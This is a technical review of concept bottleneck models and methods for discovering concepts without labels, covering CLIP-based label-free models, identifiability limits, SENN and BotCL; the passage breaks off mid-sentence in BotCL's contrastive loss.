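# Unsupervised Concept Discovery in Concept Bottleneck Models

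## Concept bottleneck models and the reasons to do without concept labels

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) classifies an input, usually an image, in two steps. It first scores the input for concepts, which are properties that a person can name, such as "striped wing" or "red head". It then predicts the class, such as the species of a bird, from those scores alone. An ordinary neural network also turns an image into intermediate numbers, but those numbers rarely have an obvious meaning individually, so researchers call such a network a black-box model. A CBM has one layer that people should be able to read, in which each entry, called a unit, should stand for one concept.

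The original concept bottleneck models needed a label for every concept on every training image. A photograph labelled with its species, for example, also needed a label for whether the wing is striped. Since 2018, a growing group of methods has dropped these concept labels. These methods find the concepts during training, and a person or a language model works out afterwards what they are. It is far from obvious that units found this way match anything a person would call a concept, or that they predict the class as well as concepts people chose.

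### From concept scores to a class

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the general recipe, adopting a design that face and animal recognisers had used about a decade earlier. A function g maps the input x to k concept scores, and a second function f, the head, maps those scores to a class, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Training uses the input x, its concept labels c and its class label y to reduce two losses. The concept loss measures how far each concept score in g(x) is from its label in c, and the task loss measures how far the prediction f(g(x)) is from y.

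Koh and colleagues combined the two losses in three ways:

- **Independent training** fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict the class from the true concept labels. Only at test time does f receive the imperfect scores that g produces.
- **Sequential training** fits g first and then fits f on the scores that g actually produces, so the head can adapt to the errors of g.
- **Joint training** fits both at once, by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ is a positive number that the designer picks.

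A very large λ makes joint training close to sequential training. As λ goes to zero, the concept labels stop affecting training, and the model becomes an ordinary black-box network. A model without concept labels starts from that limit, so its designers have to replace the concept loss with something else.

Suppose a model with three concepts is given a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker in deep shade. It must choose between that species and the red-bellied woodpecker, which has a striped back and a head that is only partly red.

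| Concept | Score | Weight for red-headed | Weight for red-bellied |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-red head | 0.2 | +4 | −1 |
| striped back | 0.4 | −2 | +3 |
| long bill | 0.9 | +1 | +1 |

A linear head multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. The red-headed woodpecker gets 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.9 = 0.9 and the red-bellied woodpecker gets −0.2 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the model picks the wrong bird. A birder who looks at the table can find the fault at once, because the head in the photograph is plainly red all over. She sets that score to 1. The sums become 4.1 and 1.1, and the prediction flips. (It would have flipped at any value above 0.4.)

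Changing a concept score by hand is called an intervention. It can correct a mistake, as here, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) adds that an expert can use it to give the model a hint in a shared vocabulary. It can also test what the model would do if a score were different, such as whether it would still predict severe arthritis if the score for bone spurs were zero. On knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted scores with radiologists' readings, and two replacements per image cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

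Correcting concept values by hand helps only if the units track their concepts. When the same researchers set λ too low in joint training, putting in the true concept values made the predictions slightly worse. It is also not always clear which number to put in. The heads of their sequential and joint bird models read raw scores with no fixed range, so the researchers used the 5th percentile of each score over the training images for "absent" and the 95th for "present". Park (2026) notes in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that a standard CBM treats concepts as independent given the image, so correcting "black crown" does not change the score for "black throat", although the two usually occur together. A CBM can also suffer from leakage, in which the concept scores carry class information beyond the named concepts.

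In the toy table, "long bill" adds 0.9 to both birds' scores, so it never affects the choice between them. This does no harm when there are only three concepts, but in a model with thousands, small terms like it can obscure the explanation. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built a model with about 4,500 concepts for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they let all its weights be nonzero, the ten largest contributions made up almost none of the model's score for a picture of a poodle. The rest came from 4,512 other terms.

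The usual remedy is a sparse head. Training adds a penalty, made up mostly of the summed absolute sizes of the weights, that pushes a weight to exactly zero unless it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Oikarinen and colleagues set the penalty so that each class kept 25 to 35 non-zero weights, which lowered accuracy somewhat. People can then read a class as a short list of concepts and edit their weights. When the model misclassified a hamper as a shopping basket, the researchers raised the weight of "made of rope or string" for hampers and lowered it for baskets. Five such edits, which changed ten weights in total, corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong.

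### What concept labels cost

Most work on CBMs tests them on CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to answer 28 questions about each photograph. The answers give 312 yes-or-no attributes per image, or roughly 3.7 million labels for a dataset that is small by current standards. Wah and colleagues warned that these attribute labels are more error-prone and subjective than class labels.

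The warning was justified, because each attribute mark came from a single worker who was not a birder, and where one worker saw a red belly another chose "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. For example, if workers marked more than half the crows as having black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had. This left 112 of the 312 attributes, and these are the "CUB concepts" in most later papers.

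The vote removes noise by giving every image of a species the same concept labels. Males, females and young birds of one species are all labelled with the same colours, and a crow is labelled black-winged during training even if its wings are out of sight. A unit can therefore predict these labels well by recognising the species when no wing is visible, so even careful human labels are an imperfect standard for what a unit should represent.

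Expert labels can cover features that are too rare to be useful for training. Radiologists had graded the knee x-rays for 18 clinical features besides overall severity, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight because each was absent from at least 95% of the images. The model had too few positive cases to learn these features, and keeping them made its severity grades worse.

Concept labels do have benefits, though. In the x-ray task, a sequential bottleneck matched the black-box model with about a quarter of the training data. When Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict each bird attribute from an ordinary network's representations, they got 9% of the labels wrong, against 3% for a model trained on the attributes. They advised training on the concepts that practitioners use wherever those are known. The case for doing without labels is stronger where there is no agreed list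 of concepts, or where nobody can pay for millions of labels.

### CLIP and the label-free bottleneck

The first widely used way to avoid concept labels relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. One network turns images into vectors, and the other turns texts into vectors in the same space. Training compares every image with every text in a batch of N pairs. It raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) for the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. The batches contain 32,768 pairs, so each image is compared with 32,767 wrong texts.

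After training, anyone can write a phrase such as "a red head", compute its vector, and measure how well the phrase fits any photograph, without any photographs labeled for red heads.

Oikarinen and colleagues built their label-free CBM (LF-CBM) on that ability. For each class, they asked GPT-3, a language model, for the features most important for recognising it, the things most often seen around it, and its broader categories. They then removed phrases of more than 30 characters, near-duplicates, phrases that CLIP hardly detects in the training images, and phrases too close to a class name, which would give useless explanations such as "it is a cat because it is a cat". For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, this stage reduced 177 proposals to 147.

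The next step is to train the bottleneck. The backbone, the network that turns the raw image into features, stays frozen and need not be CLIP. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining phrase. For each phrase, training then looks for a direction in the backbone's features whose scores vary across the images as CLIP's do. To measure agreement, the method standardises both sets of scores, cubes them, and takes their cosine similarity. Cubing gives most of the weight to the images where the concept is strongest. A score three standard deviations above the mean counts as 27, while a score one deviation above it counts as 1. The method then drops directions whose scores agree too poorly with CLIP's on held-out images, which reduced CIFAR-10 from 147 concepts to 142. The last step adds a sparse head on top of the bottleneck.

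Interventions still work to a limited extent. The model classified one ImageNet picture of a strainer as "poke bonnet", a kind of hat, because the unit for "a hat" had a score of 2.70. Setting that score to zero corrected the prediction. However, a score of zero means the average over the training images, not the absence of a hat, and the scores are not probabilities.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well the units fit their names by showing paid raters the ten images that most activated each unit, along with its phrase. The raters agreed that the phrase matched in 76% of cases, compared with 65% for units of the ordinary backbone that an automatic method had named. The improvement is smaller than the word "interpretable" might suggest, and the top ten images are weak evidence of how a unit responds to other images. Park adds that concept scores of this sort are only as reliable as CLIP,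 which can misjudge what a single image contains. For specialised fields such as medicine, Oikarinen and colleagues recommended human labels where they exist.

### Why a fixed list can fail

LF-CBM removes the need for concept labels but still uses a list of concepts written before training. Such a list can be flawed in several ways, whether a person or a model writes it.

Some concepts apply to things in photographs but cannot be seen in them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives "spicy" and "loud" as examples. If a model scores such a concept anyway, the score must reflect something else. Other concepts are missing from the data. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are vehicles and animals, but GPT-3 suggested "a mechanic" and "a coffee mug" as concepts for them, and only the filters removed these.

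A list can also be too weak to separate the classes even when all its concepts are visible. Oikarinen and colleagues found ImageNet errors of this type, and remark that two species of snake may differ in fine patterns that are hard to put into words. The source of the list matters too. When they took concepts for the birds from ConceptNet, a general knowledge graph, it had no concepts for names like "Groove billed Ani", and accuracy fell to about 2%.

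A deeper objection, raised by Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, is that fitting a list of concepts to an existing backbone network assumes the network already encodes them, which nobody can know in advance. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) similarly criticizes lists written without regard to the training data or the image encoder. De Santis and colleagues argue that where a network is better than people at a task, its concepts may be worth learning from. They cite work that taught chess grandmasters concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero, concepts that no list written beforehand could have included.

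The prospect of finding concepts that no one had thought of is attractive, but no one has yet checked those concepts, and these methods give up the labels that could have been used to check them.

### What "unsupervised" means

Researchers in this area have used the word "unsupervised" loosely. Radford and colleagues noted that four earlier papers on learning about images from accompanying text had described their methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised, respectively. In work on concept bottleneck models, "unsupervised" refers to three different practices.

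In its loosest use, "unsupervised" means only that no person labelled the concepts. LF-CBM qualifies, since its vocabulary comes from GPT-3 and is fixed before training. So does the model in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025), whose vocabulary is 20,000 common English words. It starts from a finished image classifier and trains a small network to map the classifier's features into a text encoder's space, so that the similarities between an image and the class names reproduce the classifier's own probabilities for those classes. The model can then score any other word against the image. Sammani et al. call this scoring "concept discovery", and by "unsupervised" they mean that the head needs no training, because its weights are the similarities between each word and each class name.

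Text similarity can also select irrelevant words. For the bird called a drake, these included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associated the name more strongly with the rapper than with the duck. Sammani and colleagues report that such words contribute only about 0.01% of the class score, and that "duck" also ranks high. Still, the model can only use words on the list.

Other models discover their concepts and then name them. De Santis and colleagues break up the features of a trained classifier with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites features as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They then show a language model the images that activate each dictionary entry and ask it for a name. The names come last, and they are guesses about something that already exists. The bottleneck of Schrodi and colleagues stops before that step: its discovered concepts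 have numbers, and anyone who wants to know what number 1985 stands for has to look at the images. (Its score drops when the saw blade disappears from a picture of a chainsaw.)

In the strict sense, unsupervised concept discovery covers only models whose concepts come out of training, whether or not those concepts are named. Usage is moving toward this definition. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating CBMs, tests five models under the heading "unsupervised", not including LF-CBM, and describes them by how they discover concepts. One of the five, D-CBM, cuts images into segments and clusters them. Several of the five discover thousands of concepts, up to 8,192 in one case. *AnyBottle* (2026) objects that bottlenecks this large exceed what any task needs and are harder to inspect.

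Almost all of these models depend on class labels. Schrodi and colleagues find concepts without labels, but the classifiers they decompose were trained on class labels, as is the sparse head they add. Sammani and colleagues use no labels themselves, but the classifier they copy was trained on them. An exception is *S²COPE* (2026), which trains a concept generator on feedback from unlabelled images and needs neither class names nor image labels to propose or select concepts.

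## Why training on class labels does not fix what a unit means

A class label records which bird is in a photograph, but not which property of the bird each unit should track. Training on class labels therefore constrains only how well the units predict the label together. Many different sets of units can predict it equally well, and the training data then give no reason to prefer one set to another. In statistical terms, the meaning of a discovered concept is often not identifiable, because more than one meaning is compatible with the data.

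Some of the freedom is harmless. Swapping two units along with their weights, or doubling a unit's scores and halving its weights, leaves the units as readable as before, but mixing two concepts makes them harder to read.

### Two concepts and a rotation

Imagine a bottleneck with two units, c₁ for how red a bird's head is and c₂ for how long its bill is. Across photographs, the two scores are independent and standard normal (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1). Now replace them with

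u₁ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and u₂ = (c₁ − c₂)/√2.

On a plot of the scores, this turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. Both new scores are normal, because sums and differences of independent normal variables are normal. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, since they are jointly normal. The new pair therefore has the same distribution as the old one, and we cannot tell from any statistic of the scores which pair is the original.

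The head can compensate for the change by adjusting its weights. If it scored a class as w₁c₁ + w₂c₂, then weights of (w₁ + w₂)/√2 on u₁ and (w₁ − w₂)/√2 on u₂ give the same total for every bird. The two models make identical predictions, so extra class labels cannot distinguish them. The same is true for any angle other than 45 degrees, so there are infinitely many equally good models.

The difference appears when someone intervenes. Take a bird with a very red head and a bill of average length, so that c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 0. Its rotated scores are both 1.41. A user who sets u₁ to zero, hoping to remove one property, gets c₁ = 1 and c₂ = −1, which describes a bird with a less red head and a shorter bill than average.

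A sparse head seems to offer a way out, because its penalty on the summed absolute weights (the L1 penalty) does change under rotation. If the class score is simply c₁, the original units need one weight of 1, at a cost of 1. The rotated units need two weights of 1/√2, at a cost of √2, or about 1.41. Here the penalty leads training to the original axes. But if the class score is c₁ + c₂, the original units cost 2 and the rotated ones only √2, so training ends up with the mixtures. With one class that depends on c₁ and another that depends on (c₁ + c₂)/√2, both pairs of units cost 1 + √2 and the tie is back. (These sums assume that all units have the same variance. Otherwise training could cut the penalty by inflating the scores and shrinking the weights.)

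So the penalty selects the units that suit the task. In the second case, the selected unit is the class score itself, up to scale, which makes the explanation circular. A mixture can still be meaningful, though. If c₁ were a bird's height and c₂ its width, the sum would be roughly its size and the difference its slimness, and people have words for these as well as for height and width.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, describe the problem in general terms by treating concepts as hidden variables that have some distribution and produce the network's features. Two such models are equivalent if they give the same distribution of features. For example, suppose the d concepts are independent standard normal variables and the features are a matrix G times the concepts. The features then have covariance GGᵀ. Replacing G with GR for any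 rotation R gives the same covariance, and therefore the same distribution of features.

The ambiguity arises with discrete variables as well as normal ones. In another of their examples, a feature takes the values u and v half the time each. In one account, concept state c always produces u and state d always produces v. In the other, state a is present three quarters of the time and produces u two thirds of the time and v otherwise, while the rarer state b always produces v. Under the first account, a value of v means the concept is certainly in state d, but under the second, a and b are equally likely, so renaming the states cannot make the two accounts agree.

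### The impossibility theorem

Researchers studying disentangled representations encountered this problem before most concept-discovery models existed. They aim to recover factors such as colour, shape and position from unlabelled images, with a separate unit for each. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

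Their theorem concerns d factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), with d greater than 1, whose joint density is the product of the separate densities, p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). The factors are thus continuous and independent. There is then an infinite family of one-to-one maps f, from the set of values z can take onto itself, with two properties:

- ∂fᵢ(v)/∂vⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j and almost every v, so changing any one factor changes every entry of f(z).
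- P(z ≤ v) = P(f(z) ≤ v) for all v in that set, so z and f(z) have the same distribution.

Even if a method finds units that match z perfectly, the same images could equally well have come from a process whose true factors are f(z), in which case every unit would be a mixture of the true factors. The two processes produce identical distributions of images, so a method that uses only images cannot distinguish them, no matter how many images it has. The 45-degree rotation is one such f for normal factors. The theorem also covers uniform factors, even though rotation alone would change their distribution.

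The impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues covers only independent factors, although they expected a similar result for dependent ones. It also assumes that the factors have densities, which yes-or-no concepts do not have. Because it rules out success only for arbitrary data-generating processes, real images may still have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. Such a method needs assumptions that narrow its possible solutions and also hold for the data.

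The theorem does not cover class labels, which are extra information. With a flexible head, they make no difference, because if a function h maps z to the class, then undoing f and applying h gives the same class from the mixed factors. A linear head rules out many alternatives because it cannot undo most curved maps, but it does not rule out rotations. According to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, comparing classes can identify the hidden concepts if the classes are diverse enough, without assumptions about the type of concept or the form of the generating process. This makes class labels more useful than the two-unit example suggests, but only if the data contain that diversity. For example, if every species has either both a black crown and a black throat or neither, comparing species cannot separate the two concepts.

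### Fourteen thousand models

The theorem does not rule out methods that happen to work in practice, so the same researchers looked for them. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports results from more than 14,000 models, covering six methods, each trained with six settings of its main penalty and 50 random seeds on eight datasets. All six methods are versions of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (ten in this study) and rebuilds the image from them. Each version adds a penalty meant to make those numbers separate the factors. The images showed simple shapes, toy objects or a robot arm. The researchers knew the factors behind each image but used them only to score the models after training.

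The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty setting together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

Picking out the good runs would reduce the effect of random variation, but the researchers found no way to do this without the true factors. Quantities available during training, such as the reconstruction error, showed no consistent relation to the scores. The researchers also took the setting that worked best on a dataset with known factors and used it on another dataset. This did at least as well as a random choice 59.6% of the time, and 52.7% when the measure of success changed too.

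The measures could disagree even when the factors were known. Two models that looked about equally good at separating the factors scored 0.66 and 0.33 on one measure but 0.77 and 0.94 on another, which reversed their ranking.

These models had no class labels and no pretrained backbone, so the percentages do not apply to CBMs, though the selection problem does to some extent. If ten training runs give equally accurate bottlenecks with different units, accuracy does not indicate which one has readable units. Locatello and colleagues add that showing a good run exists does not help anyone find it.

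### Assumptions that can break the tie

Concept-discovery methods therefore depend on assumptions besides the class labels, and each assumption holds for some concepts and fails for others.

The oldest way to identify the original axes is to assume that the concept scores are not normally distributed. Suppose two independent scores, c₁ and c₂, are uniform between −1 and 1, so their joint values fill a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new scores, u₁ and u₂, that depend on each other. When u₁ is at its maximum, for example, c₁ and c₂ must both be 1, so u₂ must be 0. A search for independent scores will therefore find the original axes. Linear independent component analysis, a method from signal processing, uses this fact. It assumes that the concepts are independent and that the features mix them linearly. Neither assumption is safe for photographs of birds, where many markings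 occur together.

Sparsity can apply to images as well as to the head. A sparse autoencoder, for example, relies on the assumption that few concepts are present in an image at a time. Squires and Ravikumar suggest writing such assumptions down as an explicit set of allowed concept distributions. As in the two-unit example, suppose an image contains two concepts at strength 1, with dictionary vectors of length 1 at right angles. The L1 penalty is 2 if the concepts are described separately, but √2 if one merged vector describes both. Sparsity therefore favours a single unit for two properties that nearly always occur together.

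Requiring yes-or-no scores rules out the rotation, because it would turn scores of 0 or 1 into 0, 0.71 or 1.41. Such scores suit "has a crest" better than the severity of arthritis, and they still allow other mixtures. If a red head and a long bill each occur in half of the photographs, independently, then "exactly one of the two" also occurs in half of them and is independent of the red head. A network could learn a unit for "exactly one of the two" in place of "long bill", though a linear head could not always make the same predictions from it.

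Some methods tie each unit to a region of the image. This can separate the wing from the bill, but not the colour of the bill from its shape, and it assumes that every concept has a location, which body size and lighting do not. Other methods require the units to hold enough information to rebuild the image or its features. This discourages units that only detect the class, because they discard too much. However, rotated units hold the same information as the originals, so they rebuild the image equally well. Reconstruction also gives weight to whatever fills many pixels, which in a bird photograph may be the sky.

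### When a unit matches a human concept

Judging whether any of these assumptions has worked requires a definition of success. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) proposes one called alignment. In its thought experiment, a person has a knob for each concept they understand. Turning a knob changes the corresponding property of the scene, and the person watches the units. If it is clear which unit belongs to which knob, the person can give the unit the knob's name.

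Formally, let Gᵢ be the human concepts and Mⱼ the units. The units are aligned if each can be written as Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ), where π(j) is the one concept assigned to unit j, μⱼ is a function and Nⱼ is independent noise, under two conditions:

1. Every human concept has at least one unit, and Mⱼ stays the same as long as its own concept is fixed, even if someone forcibly changes all the other factors.
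2. Averaged over the noise, Mⱼ either always rises or always falls as its concept increases.

The rotated units fail the first condition because changing the head colour changes both of them. Marconato and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to disentanglement, and that disentanglement is not enough. For example, a unit that depends only on bill length could score high for short and long bills and low for medium ones. It would meet the first condition, but a person would struggle to interpret it. The second condition excludes such a unit.

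Alignment is always relative to an observer. "Intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but useless in one for a patient, and a colour-blind observer may lack a distinction that affects the image. The definition also excludes leakage. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a model learns the shape and size of a small figure from full concept labels, and a classifier then uses only those two units to predict which corner the figure is near. If the classifier beats chance, the units carry information about position and are not aligned.

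The concepts in a photograph can't be adjusted directly, so people usually name discovered units by collecting examples with known concept values and looking for units that vary with them. Naming the units therefore still requires concept labels, and how many are needed is a practical question.

### What a few labels add

Fixing what each unit means with concept labels alone takes an enormous number of labels. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) counts the possible mappings from true concepts to units and shows how labels reduce the count. Labeling every concept on every possible input leaves only the correct mapping, but that many labels may be too expensive to collect.

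*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) needs far fewer concept labels because it learns concepts in two stages. The first stage learns units without concept labels, using causal representation learning. This approach aims to recover the variables behind the data even when they influence one another. If the method's assumptions hold, it finds the right variables, but their order is unknown and each may be rescaled or nonlinearly distorted. The second stage uses a small set of examples with concept values to match each unit to its concept.

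For each concept, the second stage fits a regression on all units at once. Each unit enters as a group of p transformed versions of itself, which allows for curved relations. A penalty called the group lasso pushes whole groups of weights to zero, and the size of a group's remaining weights measures how well its unit fits the concept. The method then matches each concept to a different unit, choosing the matching with the largest total size.

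For this regression, Fokkema and colleagues prove that the entire matching is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the number n of labelled examples satisfies

n ≥ 64c²σ²(p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ))/E².

Here d is the number of concepts, σ² is the variance of the noise in the concept values, and E is half the size of the smallest true group of weights. The constant c grows with the correlation between units. The number of labelled examples required grows only logarithmically with the number of concepts. With p = 1 and δ = 0.05, going from 10 concepts to 100 raises it by about 40%. But the formula still gives about 25,000 labelled examples for 10 concepts, true weights of size 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and correlations between units of at most 1/28.

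The proof also rests on strong assumptions. The first stage must have succeeded perfectly, and the human concepts must be the variables that generated the data, up to order and one-to-one transformation. The proof therefore assumes that the rotation problem does not arise. The correlation between any two units must also stay below 1/14 (about 0.07), a limit that units for the crowns and throats of real birds would probably exceed. A more flexible version with kernels drops the fixed set of transformations, but its guarantee holds only as the number of labels goes to infinity.

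In the experiments, the matching worked at much higher correlations than the proof allows and often needed only 20 to 100 labelled examples. The following results are for the linear version, and each pair of figures comes from a different first-stage model. R² is the share of a variable's variation that its matched unit accounts for.

| Data | First stage | Wrong matches, 20 labels | Wrong matches, 100 labels | R², 10,000 labels |
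|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 10 variables | DMS-VAE | 0% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Synthetic, 10 variables | iVAE | 41% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Rendered 3D objects | CITRIS-VAE | 34% | 3% | 0.44 |
| Rendered 3D objects | iVAE | 24% | 0% | 0.48 |

An ordinary neural network used for the matching usually reached a somewhat higher R², but took about 100 times as much computing time. The choice of first stage mattered more than the choice of matching method. On the synthetic data, 10,000 labels were enough to match every iVAE unit to the right variable, yet those units accounted for only 28% of the variation. First-stage methods of this kind also need something beyond separate photographs, such as sequences in time, records of interventions, or assumptions about the form of the process behind the images.

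## Learning concepts together with the task in SENN and BotCL

Some models learn their concepts and classifier together from images and class labels. Class labels do not determine what a unit represents, so their designers add losses that favour some sets of units over others. SENN (2018) and BotCL (2023), which adopted some of SENN's ideas, illustrate the uses and limits of these losses.

### Self-explaining neural networks

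Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from linear regression. People can read a linear model because every input has a known meaning, every weight shows how much its input counts, and the contributions simply add up. A self-explaining neural network (SENN) keeps the sum but learns both the inputs to it and the weights. Its score for a class is

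f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

Here h₁(x) to hₖ(x) are the concept scores, which one network computes from the image x. Another network computes the weights θ₁(x) to θₖ(x) separately for each image. In the woodpecker example, "all-red head" had a weight of +4 for the red-headed woodpecker in every photograph, but in SENN that weight could be +4 in one photograph and −1 in the next.

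SENN is therefore not a CBM in the strict sense, since the image affects the prediction through the weights as well as the concept scores. The weights alone could even determine the prediction. If h₁(x) were 1 for every image and the other scores were 0, the class score would be θ₁(x), the output of an ordinary black-box network. The design allows this because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rely mainly on θ for the model's power. For CIFAR-10, θ has five convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) and h has two.

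A stability loss limits what the weights can do. The weights should change little between neighbouring images unless the concept scores change too, so training penalises

‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖,

where ∇ₓf(x) is the response of the class score to small changes in each pixel, and Jₕ(x) holds the same responses for each concept score. The product rule shows what this measures. The response ∇ₓf is the sum of all θᵢ∇hᵢ, which comes from changing concept scores, plus the sum of all hᵢ∇θᵢ, which comes from changing weights. Subtracting θᵀJₕ removes the part due to concept scores and leaves the part due to weights. When the loss is zero, the model behaves near x like a linear model with fixed weights. In the example with h₁ stuck at 1, the loss equals the size of ∇ₓf itself, so training penalises the model for responding to the image at all.

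Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also set three requirements for the concepts:

- **Fidelity:** the concept scores should preserve the relevant information in the image. SENN trains h as half of an autoencoder, so a decoder must rebuild the image from the concept scores, and training penalises the difference.
- **Diversity:** a few concepts that do not overlap should be enough to describe an image. A sparsity penalty pushes most concept scores for any one image towards zero.
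- **Grounding:** a person should understand each concept at once. No loss enforces this. After training, the researchers show the images with the highest score for each concept and leave the reader to interpret them.

The total loss is the classification loss, plus λ times the stability loss, plus ξ times the autoencoder's losses. A larger λ makes the weights steadier but can reduce accuracy.

### Tests of SENN

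Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested SENN on simple data. On MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, it classified 99.11% of test images correctly without the stability loss and 98.7% with that loss at the strongest setting they tried. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 78.56%, which they considered normal for a network of that size. On COMPAS, a dataset of defendants' characteristics with risk scores from a commercial algorithm, SENN reached 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. However, the raw inputs served as the concepts on COMPAS, so the gain did not come from concept discovery.

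The discovered concepts on MNIST included one for diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in 7s, and one for 2s written in a particular style. The concept for 2s is close to a class, so it explains little. On CIFAR-10, the concepts mostly reflected dominant colours and patterns such as vertical stripes. But they helped diagnose one mistake, in which SENN labelled a deer as a ship. According to the explanation, the blue background had counted against "deer".

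To test whether the weights reflect real importance, the researchers set each concept's weight to zero in turn and compared the drop in predicted probability with the original weight. In an additive model, this removes exactly one term from the sum, so the model's structure partly guarantees a good result. The weight alone is also an incomplete measure of importance, because a concept contributes θᵢ times hᵢ, and a positive weight on a negative score lowers the total.

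Another test searched for small changes to the input that alter the explanation as much as possible. SENN did much better than methods that explain a network after training. However, the test counted only the weights as SENN's explanation and divided their change by the change in the concept scores, so large changes in the concept scores make SENN look more stable.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, showed that SENN's concept scores are unstable. They altered the pixels of a handwritten 9, within a fixed limit, until its concept scores resembled those of a 2. SENN still classified the image as a 9, and the weights hardly changed. The stability loss constrains only how the weights respond, so training had not made the concept scores robust.

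Four graduate students later rebuilt SENN from scratch and described the results in a blog post, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They matched the published accuracy on MNIST and COMPAS, but their accuracy fell more steeply than in the original when they raised λ. They struggled to find explanations that made sense, and the ones they found were not typical. They pointed out that sparsity limits how many units are active in an image but doesn't stop them from overlapping, so one unit could still respond to both thickness and roundness. They thought it arbitrary to define a concept by its highest-scoring images, since the lowest-scoring images might suggest a different meaning.

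The students then replaced the autoencoder with a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with a stronger penalty that pushes its units towards independence. They could then vary one unit and watch the reconstructed digit change, which shows more about the unit than a few top images do. The concepts still overlapped, which fits Locatello and colleagues' finding that penalties of this kind do not reliably separate the factors behind an image.

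### How BotCL computes its concept scores

BotCL, short for bottleneck concept learner, drops the image-dependent weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, gave each unit one fixed weight per class, so BotCL is a CBM in the strict sense. They also tied each unit to places in the image. For a photograph of a bird, the model works as follows:

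1. The backbone, a pretrained image network such as ResNet-18, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors, one for each of 49 positions. Each vector has 128 entries.
2. Each unit has a concept prototype, a vector that the model learns during training. Small networks transform the prototype and the features at each position, together with a code for the position, and a dot product measures how well they match.
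3. A sigmoid function squeezes each match into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the unit's attention at that position.
4. The concept score is t = tanh(sum of the unit's attention over all positions), where tanh maps a positive sum to a value between 0 and 1.
5. A linear head without a constant term turns the concept scores into class scores.

The attention maps show where in the photograph a unit responds, for example at the head or the legs. Several units can attend to the same position, since colour and texture may be separate concepts there. For handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues made the units compete for each position instead.

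A concept score depends on how much of the image the unit attends to, although Wang and colleagues describe it as the presence or absence of a concept. The score is the tanh of the attention summed over all positions, so full attention at one position gives 0.76, at two positions 0.96, and at three 0.995. Faint attention of 0.02 at all 49 positions adds up to 0.98 and gives a score of 0.75, about the same as full attention at one position. The head receives only the score, so it cannot distinguish these two cases.

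### The losses that shape BotCL's units

Four losses accompany the classification loss. One, which Wang and colleagues call self-supervision, has two versions. The reconstruction version, as in SENN, uses a decoder to rebuild the image from the concept scores. They expected this to work only where concepts have fixed positions, as in MNIST, where the sharp angle of a 7 is nearly always at the top right. A few dozen scores cannot encode where a bird sits in a photograph or what is behind it, so for photographs they used a contrastive loss, which compares pairs of images.

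The contrastive loss first rescales every concept score to the range from −1 to 1 by t̂ = 2t − 1. For two images with rescaled scores t̂ and t̂′, it takes the dot product t̂·t̂′ and applies the sigmoid function σ. The loss for the pair is

- −log σ(t̂·t̂′) if both images belong to the same class, and
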